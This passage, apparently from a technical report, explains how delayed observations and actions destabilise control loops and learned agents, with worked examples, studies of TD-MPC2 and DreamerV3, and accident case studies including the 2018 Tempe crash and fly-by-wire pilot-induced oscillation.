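This equation contains the whole loop. Past displacements cause forecast errors, forecast errors cause the next displacement, and that displacement causes further forecast errors. All the weights on the right are positive, so their sum decides the outcome. If it is below 1, each new state is smaller than the largest of the states that produced it, and the displacement dies out. If it is above 1, a lasting displacement reproduces itself at a larger size. The sum is 1.2(1.1^Δ − 1):

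| Delay Δ | Sum of the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | stable |
| 3 | 0.40 | stable |
| 5 | 0.73 | stable |
| 6 | 0.93 | stable |
| 7 | 1.14 | unstable |
| 8 | 1.37 | unstable |

With a delay of six steps, a displacement eventually shrinks by about 1.6 per cent per step. With a delay of seven steps and the same physical system, model and gain, it grows by about 2.5 per cent per step and doubles roughly every 28 steps. An engineer who tested this agent with a six-step delay would see it recover slowly from every gust, but the agent would fail if the delay increased by one step.

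The agent fails here by pushing too weakly. Holding the system at a constant displacement takes a push of one fifth of that displacement, but the model predicts that one tenth is enough. At long delays, the forecast depends more on the pending actions, and the model overestimates their effect. The true state then drifts away in one direction instead of oscillating.

Changing the gain does not solve the problem, because at seven steps of delay the loop is unstable for every gain that would stabilise the system described by the model. A better model helps only a little. Halving the model's error, by using a factor of 1.15, extends the longest stable delay from six steps to eight. Cutting the error to a tenth, by using a factor of 1.19, extends it to sixteen.

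An overestimate can be just as dangerous. A model with a factor of 1.3 gives the same type of equation but with negative weights, so the agent pushes too hard. This loop is also stable for delays of up to six steps and unstable from seven, but when it is unstable, the state swings from side to side by growing amounts, and each full swing takes about twelve steps.

Stable systems have a milder version of the same problem. Davison and Tonita (2005), in *Performance Limitations in Control Systems with Sensor Time Delays*, studied linear systems that are stable without control, with the aim of automating radiotherapy, where computing a tumour's position from images takes time. They proved that an estimator can fully restore the loop's ability to follow a target despite the delay, but can't restore its original insensitivity to model error. The minimum sensitivity to model error that they derived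 rises with the delay and is the same with or without an estimator. For example, increasing the delay from one sample to two more than halves the range of frequencies over which sensitivity can be kept to 1 per cent or less.

### Limits that apply to every linear controller

A different controller might tolerate the wrong model for longer than the one above. But control theory limits how much any controller can improve if the system has an unstable pole p, which means that a small displacement grows like $e^{pt}$ unless something corrects it. The usual example is a stick balanced on a hand. If all the stick's mass is at the top, p is √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity and ℓ is the stick's length, so shorter sticks fall faster.

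Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, gives the limit for one unstable pole and a delay τ:

$$M_t \ge e^{p\tau}$$

Here $M_t$ is the highest value, over all frequencies, of |T|, which determines how much model error the loop can tolerate. The loop is certain to remain stable if the relative error in the model's response at each frequency is below 1/|T|. The formula therefore means that, for any linear controller, some model error of relative size $e^{-p\tau}$ or less can destabilise the loop. This size is 72 per cent when pτ is 0.33, 37 per cent when pτ is 1, and 14 per cent when pτ is 2.

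The proof starts from the fact that any controller that stabilises the system must make T equal to 1 at s = p, as Automatic Control LTH's *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019) explains. The delay contributes a factor of $e^{-p\tau}$ at that point, so the rest of T must equal $e^{p\tau}$ there. The maximum modulus principle, a theorem of complex analysis, implies that the peak of this remaining part over all frequencies is at least $e^{p\tau}$. The delay shifts oscillations in time but does not change their size, so it can't lower the peak.

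In the single-number system, $e^{p\tau}$ becomes 1.2^Δ, which is 3.0 at six steps of delay and 6.2 at ten. The percentages refer to error in the model's predicted response to a push, which can be much larger than the error in its one-step prediction. The model with a factor of 1.1 misses the next state by 8 per cent, but it predicts that a constant push can hold twice the displacement it really can.

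Stein (2003), in the published version of his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, derives the difficulty from a conservation law. Let |S| be the factor by which feedback changes the effect of a disturbance at each frequency ω. Feedback helps where |S| is below 1 and makes matters worse where it is above 1. Then

$$\int_0^\infty \ln |S(i\omega)|\, d\omega = \pi \sum_i \mathrm{Re}(p_i)$$

for every controller that stabilises a system with one input and one output, provided both system and controller have finite bandwidth. The sum runs over all unstable poles. For a stable system it is zero, so an improvement at some frequencies costs an equal deterioration at others. An unstable system starts with a debt, which grows with the speed of the instability.

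Stein points out that real hardware responds predictably only up to a certain frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth, so a designer can't spread this deterioration thinly over an infinite range of frequencies, as theory would allow. Delay reduces the usable range further. According to Automatic Control LTH's rules of thumb, the loop has to respond faster than p to control the instability, but with reasonable safety margins it can't respond faster than about 1.6/τ.

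Stein's example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its unstable pole reached 6 radians per second, and its structure and computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40. From these two numbers and the desired response, Stein calculated that |S| had to rise to at least 1.75 at some frequencies, which was too high for the usual military safety margins. Several teams had already failed to find a controller that met them, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exemption. Stein recommends an available bandwidth at least ten times the unstable pole.

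For balancing a stick, Åström recommends keeping pτ below 0.33. Under this limit, a person with a neural lag of 0.07 seconds can robustly balance a stick longer than about half a metre, while a camera-based controller with a lag of 0.02 seconds can balance one as short as about four centimetres. The minimum length rises with the square of the delay. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) suggests testing such limits by hand with an extensible pointer.

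These formulas assume a known delay. There is also an absolute limit when the delay is uncertain and one controller has to work for every value from zero to some maximum. *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) proved that this maximum is finite for linear controllers with fixed settings if and only if the system has an unstable pole other than zero. For a single real pole p, the limit is 2/p, a formula also given in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018). For a one-metre stick, that is 0.64 seconds, compared with about 0.1 seconds under Åström's rule. Middleton and Miller warn that a controller that comes close to 2/p is impractical because it can be very sensitive to other errors.

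Linear controllers whose settings vary over time can exceed the 2/p limit. Neural networks are not linear, so none of these theorems directly covers a reinforcement learning agent. But a smooth policy usually behaves like a linear one close to a balance point, so the theorems indicate what it can achieve there. Proofs of stability under delay are still rare for learned agents in general, and Alves Neto lists stability certification as an open problem.

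Nonlinearity can also make matters worse, because every real motor has a maximum force. Stein notes that no controller with limited force can recover an unstable system from every state. If the action in the single-number system can't exceed 1, a displacement above 5 grows by more than 1 per step, and even an agent with perfect information can't stop it. When a gust hits the system at rest, the displacement grows unopposed until the agent observes it, so a longer delay reduces the largest gust the agent can correct. That limit is about 2.0 with five steps of delay and 0.8 with ten.

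### When the record of past actions is wrong

Predictor feedback also depends on the list of pending actions. The agent has a record of the commands it sent, but a network may lose or reorder them, and a motor may execute them later than expected. The forecast then contains an error that even a perfect model can't prevent. In the single-number system, suppose the agent sent a push of −1 five steps ago and the command was lost. The forecast still includes the push's effect, which would have grown to −2.1 by now, so the agent acts as if it has corrected a displacement that is still there.

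*Mind the Execution Gap* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in two well-known agents that use learned world models. TD-MPC2 simulates many sequences of future actions in its model, chooses a good one, executes the first action in it and then plans again. DreamerV3 keeps an internal summary of the situation and updates it at every step from the previous action and the new observation, without searching through future actions when it runs. Both assume that the action they command is the one the robot executes.

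Wen and colleagues recorded a sequence of commands planned by TD-MPC2 and replayed it from the same starting states with a delay of zero to three steps, to separate the effect of late execution from that of bad decisions. Longer delays increased the difference between commanded and executed actions and reduced the return over the next ten steps. Because the commands were identical in every replay, late execution alone caused this loss.

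Giving the planner the robot's current action did not reliably improve performance, and neither did giving it the commands waiting in the motor's buffer. Giving it the exact sequence of actions that would be executed did improve performance, but only if the planner used that sequence to simulate future states. Using it only to recalculate the rewards of the simulated plans brought no benefit. TD-MPC2 therefore fails because it predicts the consequences of one sequence of actions while the robot carries out another.

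If a command arrives late, the robot moves under a different action, but DreamerV3 wrongly attributes that past movement to the command it issued. Wen and colleagues kept the observations fixed and changed only the previous action given to the model. Supplying the executed action reduced prediction errors and raised the return for versions trained with executed actions. The benefit was inconsistent for versions trained with commanded actions, because they had learned to interpret the input differently.

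To remedy the problem in TD-MPC2, the agent sends the whole planned sequence instead of only the next action, and labels each action with its intended time step. If a new plan is late or lost, the motor continues with the newest plan it has, and if that runs out, it applies a zero action. For DreamerV3, the motor reports which action it executed along with each observation. Neither remedy changes the trained model.

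The main test of TD-MPC2 used three simulated bodies, called Dog, Walker and Hopper. Scores are relative to the return without any disturbance:

| What the motor receives | Random delay | Bursty delay | Packet loss | Reordering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current action | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| The whole planned sequence | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

The average return fell from 1.0 to 0.28 with the standard method and recovered to 0.73 with the planned sequences. In one pair of runs with reordered commands, the standard Walker lost its balance early and earned 397 points, while the one with the buffered plan stayed upright and earned 889. Most of the improvement comes from having a buffered plan, since a simpler buffer that also accepted updated plans averaged 0.72 and differed only under packet loss. Even a version given advance information about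 which commands would arrive averaged 0.82, short of full performance.

DreamerV3 gained less from knowing the executed action. Its return rose by 13 to 19 per cent of the undisturbed level under random delay, packet loss and reordering, but hardly changed under a constant delay of one or two steps. Each additional step of delay in the receipts reduced the benefit.

Wen and colleagues also compared their method with DATS and ACDA, which train an agent under delay. Without disturbance, DATS reached only 0.27 and ACDA 0.41. Under disturbance, they averaged 0.17 and 0.44, so ACDA's score did not fall. The low scores under disturbance therefore mainly reflect weaker controllers.

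All the experiments ran in simulation, although some used separate programs that exchanged real network messages. They measured return and task success, not violations of a safety limit. The headline average leaves out constant delays, where the remedy for TD-MPC2 is much less effective. On Walker, sending the planned sequence raised the return from 603 to 824 at one step of delay, but lowered it from 306 to 292 at two steps and from 194 to 84 at three. This is probably because each new plan assumes its first actions will be executed immediately, but the motor is still executing older plans when the new one arrives.

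This remedy can also hurt agents that were trained with a delay. Walker agents trained with a constant delay of two steps averaged 256 points across the disturbed conditions when they sent single actions, and 52 when they sent whole sequences. Wen and colleagues suggest that these agents had already learned to allow for late execution, so the buffer compensated for the same delay a second time.

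## When a wrong estimate becomes an unsafe action

An unstable feedback loop can drive a system into an unsafe state, but so can a wrong estimate at a critical moment, even if the loop is stable. This can happen in four ways. The agent may learn of a danger too late to avoid it, misjudge a close decision, act on an average of several possible states, or accept a small risk because doing so increases its average reward.

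### The last safe moment passes unseen

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². Its braking distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} = 18.75 \text{ m}$$

An obstacle appears 30 m ahead. An agent without delay could stop with 11.25 m to spare. With delayed observations, the agent does not yet know about the obstacle, so its pending actions hold the speed constant and the gap shrinks:

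| Delay | Distance travelled before the agent can react | Gap left | Margin after full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 30 m | 11.25 m |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 3.75 m |
| 0.7 s | 10.5 m | 19.5 m | 0.75 m |
| 1 s | 15 m | 15 m | −3.75 m |

With a delay of 1 second, the car hits the obstacle at about 6.7 m/s even if the agent brakes fully as soon as the observation arrives. A perfect estimate of the present would not help, because the last chance to stop comes 0.75 seconds after the obstacle appears, 0.25 seconds before the agent observes it.

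Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff*, give the general formula for the stopping distance with a delay of L seconds:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + vL$$

The car can stop within 30 m from speeds of up to 19.0 m/s with no delay, 16.2 m/s with a 0.5-second delay and 13.9 m/s with a 1-second delay. The agent has to choose the lower speed before it knows whether an obstacle will appear.

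A state is controllable under delay Δ if some strategy starting from it can avoid every unsafe state even though observations arrive Δ steps late. Whether a state is controllable depends on the pending actions, because the agent can't take them back. If those actions hold the speed at 15 m/s, a gap of 30 m is controllable under delays of up to 0.75 seconds, but a delay of 1 second requires a gap of at least 33.75 m.

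The set of controllable states can shrink as the delay grows, but it can't expand. This is because an agent with a shorter delay can hold back its observations and follow any strategy that is safe under a longer delay, as in Liotet's proof that delay never raises the best achievable return. The agent must also take the same actions before its first observation arrives as an agent with the longer delay would.

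Uncertainty about other road users shrinks the set further. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis, models the problem as a game against an environment that may make the worst possible move. The agent knows only which present states are possible, given its last observation and its pending actions, and an action is safe only if it is safe in all of those states. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), for example, a simulated pedestrian can move 1 m in any direction during each half-second step. After a delay of three steps, the car has to allow for every position within 3 m of the last observed one, so it must brake earlier.

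The agent's memory can also determine whether a safe action exists. Cano Córdoba gives an example with a delay of one step and two actions, a and b. If the pending action is a, choosing b next may be unsafe, and if it is b, choosing a is unsafe. An agent that remembers its pending action can stay safe by repeating it. If it doesn't remember, no action is safe in every possible state. Losing track of a command can therefore make a controllable situation uncontrollable, even if the agent's model is perfect.

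A partial warning may also come too late. *LAVQA* (2025) compares the actual collision risk with the risk perceived from late data, for self-driving vehicles that share decisions with a human. In a right-turn scenario, the perceived risk crossed the high-risk threshold 0.29 seconds late at a latency of 100 ms and 0.75 seconds late at 200 ms. At 300 ms or more, it had begun to rise but was still below the threshold when the collision occurred.

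### A small error near the limit

At a delay of 0.7 seconds, the car can still stop with 0.75 m to spare, but only if the agent brakes at once. Suppose the agent decides every 0.1 seconds, so waiting one step uses up 1.5 m, and its estimate puts the car 1 m too far back. An error of 14 cm per prediction is enough to cause this, because constant position errors add up over the seven steps in the delay window.

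An error of only 5 per cent in the estimated gap now leads the agent to calculate a margin of 1.75 m instead of 0.75 m. It concludes that it can wait one step and still have 0.25 m left. At the next step it brakes, but the true margin is already −0.75 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 3 m/s.

The same error changes the outcome only if the true margin is between 0.5 and 1.5 m. With a smaller margin, the agent brakes despite the error, and with a larger one, it can safely wait. An agent that always brakes at the last possible step often lands in this range. The margin falls by 1.5 m per step, so if the obstacle can appear at any distance, the last safe decision falls within the range in two out of three approaches. With an error of 1.5 m or more, the agent always brakes too late.

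Training an agent to maximise return can push it towards this limit. In *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023), the reward for a car joining a main road includes a small penalty for every step until it has merged, alongside terms for safety and hard braking. If waiting is penalised and a near miss is not, the policy with the highest return leaves no more room than its estimate seems to require.

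A buffer helps if it is at least as large as the error. An agent that brakes 1 m earlier than its estimate requires would have stopped in time, but at longer delays it would need a larger buffer. Braking too early can also cause accidents, so it is not always a safe default. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) simulated a remotely driven vehicle that stops immediately when it loses its connection, with a human-driven vehicle behind it. The rear-end collision rate rose with the following driver's reaction time, reaching 86 per cent at 2.5 seconds. This figure applies to preselected traffic scenes, not to ordinary driving.

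### Acting on an average

When a belief contains several very different possibilities, a model trained to minimise mean squared error learns to predict their average, which may be a state that never occurs.

Suppose the last observation showed a deer in the middle of a road, and the deer has since jumped 1 m to the left or right with equal probability. A model that predicts the middle is always wrong by 1 m, so its mean squared error is 1 m². A model that always predicts "left" is right half the time and wrong by 2 m otherwise, so its mean squared error is 2 m². Training to minimise this error therefore favours predicting the middle, even though the deer is never there.

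Now suppose the road is 4 m wide, the car is 2 m wide, and the deer blocks a width of 1 m. The car is too close to stop, but it can still steer:

| Action | Deer on the left | Deer on the right | Deer in the middle (the average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | collision | safe | collision |
| Steer right | safe | collision | collision |
| Brake in a straight line | collision | collision | collision at lower speed |

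The car has 2.5 m to pass the deer if it is on one side of the road, but would have only 1.5 m on either side if it were in the middle. An agent that relies on the average position therefore finds no way past, brakes in a straight line, and collides in both real cases. Steering to either side would avoid the deer half the time.

An agent with the full belief could recognise this, but it could not eliminate the remaining 50 per cent risk, because no single action is safe in both cases. If the car still had room to stop, braking would be safe whichever way the deer jumped. The full belief is therefore most useful early on, when the agent can respond to its uncertainty about the deer by slowing down.

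*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* discusses a similar problem. Engineers often have a robot wait for the missing observation, but a car facing a sudden obstacle can't wait. Even braking may not be enough, so the agent has to find the safest evasive manoeuvre despite its uncertainty. The paper's method can represent the agent's belief as a set of sampled states and move each one forward separately, which would keep the deer's possible left and right positions distinct.

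Other agents receive only one forecast. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* tested policies that received one predicted present state along with the old observation, and the prediction improved their return under delay. But the simulated robots in such tests move deterministically, so there is usually only one possible present state and the forecast doesn't have to average several. The result is therefore weak evidence about how these policies would do in traffic, where a pedestrian may go either way. Direct forecasting has the same problem if it produces only one state.

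### Accepting small risks for a higher return

An agent can have an accurate and complete belief and still choose a dangerous action. Suppose a car waits at a junction. Pulling out now earns 1 point and a crash costs 50. Because of the delay, there is a 1 per cent chance that another vehicle has arrived unseen. The expected result of pulling out is

$$1 - 0.01 \times 50 = 0.5$$

This is better than the zero points for waiting, so a policy trained for expected return pulls out, and it does the same at every similar junction. After 50 independent decisions, the probability of at least one crash is

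$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

Without delay, the agent could detect the other vehicle and wait in those 1 per cent of cases. It would earn 0.99 points per decision and never crash. With the delay, it can't identify those cases in time, and it risks a crash because doing so earns more reward on average than waiting.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, argues that safety is more than another reward term, because a violation can be rare but catastrophic. A crash penalty above 100 points would make the agent in the example wait, but it would not rule out crashes. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the agent would still accept any risk below 0.1 per cent. A risk just below that limit gives about a 5 per cent chance of a crash over 50 decisions and 63 per cent over 1,000. A very high penalty can also stop the agent from acting at all. With the same 1,000-point penalty, it would never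 pull out if the delay left a risk of at least 0.2 per cent at every junction.

Another reply is to separate safety from reward. In the usual formulation, which Alves Neto describes, the agent maximises its return subject to a limit d on the expected sum of safety costs c:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

If a crash has a cost of 1, the limit on expected cost per trip is 0.01 and later costs aren't discounted, the probability of a crash on each trip can't exceed 1 per cent. The agent may then take the risk at only one junction, however many points it could earn by taking it at others.

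In practice the limit may be much looser. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards. If each step in a hazard counts as 1, an agent can spend 25 steps of every episode in hazards and stay within the limit. Two of the compared algorithms, PCPO and IPO, earned higher returns but exceeded even this limit.

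A total can also hide a single dangerous step among many harmless ones. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) therefore adds up the violations at each step without letting safe steps offset them. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses safety signals from each step instead of a budget for the whole episode. Liu, Zhou and colleagues prove in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) that an agent can learn without any violation, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, if it knows a strictly safe policy from the start. Delay makes that condition harder to meet, because a policy that is safe with current observations may be unsafe with old ones.

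Neither a higher cost nor a constraint works if the belief understates the risk. Suppose the true risk at each junction is 1 per cent, but the agent's model puts it at 0.01 per cent:

| Safeguard | What the agent calculates | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Crash cost of 1,000 points | expected cost of 0.1 points per decision | 10 points |
| Crash probability of at most 1% over 50 decisions | 0.5% | 39% |

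In both cases the agent pulls out every time. Only a crash penalty above 10,000 points would stop it, and if the model assigns a crash zero probability, no finite penalty would. The robot at the edge of its track had the same problem, because its model underestimated the chance of a fall.

Training data can cause such errors. The prediction model in *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios* did poorly in some cases because its data contained only collision-free driving. Delay adds to the problem. Alves Neto warns that outdated states can also mislead the components that estimate whether an agent is meeting its constraints.

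An agent that learns by trial and error in a delayed simulator does not need an explicit belief, because it can learn the risk from crashes. This works for common dangers but can fail for rare ones. If each decision carries a 1 per cent risk of a crash, 1,000 decisions lead to about ten crashes. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 decisions produce no crash, and the agent then has nothing from which to learn to avoid the action.

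### Collisions measured at different delays

Few experiments measure how often learned agents violate a safety limit at different delays. Most studies of reinforcement learning under delay report only return. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) evaluates its agents by average return, which it describes as the procedure in related work. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* trains each agent 20 times per delay on DelayBench, a test suite that applies delays of 0 to 16 steps to eight simulated tasks, but the suite also scores only return.

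In some tasks, return also measures how long the agent avoids failure. In the inverted pendulum task, the agent earns a point for each step until the pole falls, up to 1,000. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm, earned all 1,000 points when observations were not delayed. Across the whole range of delays, it scored 0.02 on a scale from 0 (random actions) to 1 (the best result), so the pole must have fallen early at most delays. PPO, another standard algorithm, scored 0.22.

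Weng and Yun measured collisions in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a neural network that drives from camera images and had not been retrained for delay. They ran 12 drives per configuration, covering four routes at three traffic densities. With delays of up to 100 ms, between 0 and 25 per cent of drives involved a collision. The rate rose sharply at 150 ms and reached 83 to 100 per cent at 200 ms, when the car finished its route in at most one of the 12 drives.

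For delays of 100 ms and above, Weng and Yun also lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay, so the network issued five commands per second at 200 ms instead of the standard 20. At 10 m/s, an extra 100 ms adds just 1 m to the stopping distance, so late braking alone probably does not explain the jump. Less frequent commands and unstable steering may have contributed, but the experiment does not separate these causes.

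In *Delay-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative and Competitive Environments*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained four simulated vehicles to turn left at a junction without traffic lights. The vehicles started about 50 m from the centre at 10 m/s, and the agents controlled only their acceleration. The team tested delays of 0.4 and 0.8 seconds, its estimate of the combined lag of a real vehicle's sensors, computer, engine and brakes. With a 0.8-second delay, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s is 8 m past its last observed position.

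Agents without access to their pending actions succeeded in fewer than 40 per cent of trials at the longer delay, while agents with access completed the task without crashing at both delays. Chen and colleagues distinguish crashes from trials in which the vehicles got stuck, which matters because a traffic jam lowers the success rate without harming anyone. They plot the crash rates without giving the numbers, and two delays are too few to show how the risk grows with delay.

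A delay leaves an agent less time to respond, so studies of response time offer indirect evidence of its effect. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) reports that a learned emergency policy hit pedestrians in 1.4 per cent of simulated cases with 0.9 seconds left before impact, 5.0 per cent with 0.75 seconds and 21.8 per cent with 0.5 seconds. If a delay's only effect were to shorten the response time, a 0.4-second delay with 0.9 seconds left would raise the collision rate from 1.4 to 21.8 per cent.

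*OnCue* (2026) varied only the time left to respond in 291 simulated situations involving pedestrians, cyclists or vehicles. With 1 second left, the driving planner PDM-Closed collided in 25 to 92 per cent of tests, depending on the situation and the test conditions. With 3 seconds left, the rate was 16 to 92 percentage points lower. According to the study, a test without a collision does not prove that the planner responded well, because a car that arrives early may pass before the other road user gets there.

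Two studies of conventional driving software varied the delay. *CoPEM* (2022) simulated 3,000 encounters with a pedestrian. Sensor data from other vehicles helped the car detect hidden pedestrians at low latency, but did more harm than good at high latency. *COLA* (2023) reduced the longest processing delays in two driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. In simulation, failures to keep a safe distance became 73 per cent less frequent with Apollo and 47 per cent less frequent with Autoware. Such near misses are more frequent than collisions, so researchers can detect a change in safety with fewer tests.

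The number of tests matters most when the violation rate is low. If a car completes 12 drives without a collision, as some of Weng and Yun's configurations did, the true collision rate could still be as high as 22 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 drives without a collision for each delay.

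## Cases from driving, flight, insulin dosing and robotics

The accidents below involved human pilots or conventional software, not reinforcement learning, but they show how outdated information leads to dangerous actions. Learned controllers appear only in the insulin and robotics cases, where the evidence comes from simulations, one small clinical trial and laboratory robots.

### The Tempe crash

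On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the modified Volvo at about 45 mph (20 m/s), with a human operator at the wheel to supervise it. The main account of the crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

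Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still more than 100 m away, so the sensors were not late. But the software took another 4.4 seconds to produce a usable prediction, placing her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact.

To decide whether to brake, the software had to predict where she would be a few seconds later. It used her tracking history, meaning her earlier positions, and a goal that depended on the type of object. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane. An object of unknown type, labelled "other", had no goal and counted as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It did this to the woman repeatedly:

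| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane next to the car |
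| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Without a history, the software had her position but not her velocity. If a person walks at 1.4 m/s and a model predicts that she will stand still, the prediction is wrong by 1.4 m after one second and 5.6 m after four. The software restarted each prediction from an incomplete state instead of feeding one prediction into the next, so the error did not compound as it does in recursive forecasting.

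The lost history was only part of the problem. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept one classification long enough to have a short history again, but it still predicted movement along the next lane, probably because the goal it assigned to a vehicle or bicycle dominated the prediction. It could predict that someone would cross the road away from a crosswalk only if it had continually classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

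The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a pause Uber had programmed because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During the pause, either the software was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but she received no alert. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds remained. The software was not designed to brake hard to soften an unavoidable collision, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car struck the woman at 39 mph (17 m/s).

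The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the pause's effect. The car was travelling at 19.3 m/s 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 m from the point of impact. At Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s², it needed 27 m to stop, so it could no longer stop in time. If it had immediately braked at that limit, the impact speed would have been about 8 m/s, and the woman would have had another 0.4 seconds to move clear. Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have been just enough to stop it in time.

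Because of the limit on how fast braking could build up, the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop in time. At that moment, the software still predicted that she was a bicycle moving along the next lane. It recognised the emergency a full second later, and the pause then used up most of the time left to reduce the harm.

Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was inactive because Uber's system switched it off when taking control of the car. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

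After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and removed the one-second pause. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. The new version classified the woman correctly from about 88 m away and started to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is Uber's own result, and it does not isolate the effect of keeping the history because the new version included other changes.

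The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. The operator looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it, by which time her last view of the road was 5 seconds old. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each test vehicle from two to one.

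The 4.4-second delay in Tempe arose in the software that interpreted the sensor data, so testing only the sensors and processors would not have revealed it. Researchers who simulate latency in automated or remote driving usually test much shorter delays, such as the 200 ms at which Weng and Yun's simulated car crashed in most drives.

### Aircraft that respond late

A pilot can make the same mistake as the agent that corrected one displacement twice. Engineers call the result pilot-induced oscillation, although some prefer "aircraft-pilot coupling" because the aircraft's design may be as much to blame as the pilot.

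The simplest cause is an instrument that lags. Suppose a pilot wants to descend at 500 feet per minute but is descending faster. The pilot raises the nose until the vertical speed indicator shows 500, but because the needle lags, the aircraft is by then descending much more slowly. The pilot then lowers the nose until the needle shows 500 again, by which time the descent is too fast, and the cycle repeats. Some instruments reduce the problem by adding the rate of change to the reading, which in effect predicts the current value from a slightly old one.

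In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's stick and send commands to actuators that move the control surfaces. Each stage adds delay. The US military specification MIL-F-8785C allowed at most 0.1 seconds between a stick movement and the aircraft's response for the best rating, and 0.25 seconds for the lowest acceptable one.

These limits apply to small movements. With large ones, the actuators can add a delay of their own because they have a maximum speed. Suppose a control surface can move at 20 degrees per second, and the pilot commands a smooth swing back and forth every two seconds:

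| Commanded swing | Speed required | Swing achieved | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5° | 16° per second | ±5° | none |
| ±12.5° | 39° per second | ±10° | 0.20 s |
| ±20° | 63° per second | ±10° | 0.33 s |

In the last two rows the surface moves at full speed all the time. When the pilot reverses the stick, the surface keeps going in the old direction until it meets the command coming back the other way. For a swing of this kind with amplitude A, where the surface reaches only amplitude B, the lag as a fraction of a cycle is

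$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\arccos\frac{B}{A}$$

The delay for the ±20° swing is one sixth of the two-second cycle. The pilot sees too little response and pulls harder, which delays the next response even more. The delay doesn't occur in gentle flight, so a pilot who has learned how the aircraft responds to small corrections will predict the wrong response to large ones.

A prototype of Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen fighter crashed on landing in Linköping in February 1989. Its flight control system was over-sensitive to the pilot's commands but slow to respond, which led to pilot-induced oscillation, and Saab redesigned the system. In April 1992, a prototype of the Lockheed YF-22 crashed on the runway at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its actuators had reached their maximum speed, and the test pilot overcompensated as the nose pitched up and down. Another Gripen crashed at an air show in Stockholm in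 1993 after large, rapid stick movements saturated its control surfaces. The pilots survived all three crashes.

High sensitivity is dangerous here because the highest safe gain falls as the delay grows, as in the table of stabilising gains for the single-number system. In an earlier incident, in January 1974, a YF-16 prototype began to oscillate during a high-speed taxi test and veered off to the left of the runway. The pilot decided to take off, and landed safely six minutes later. The development team then reduced the gain of the roll control.

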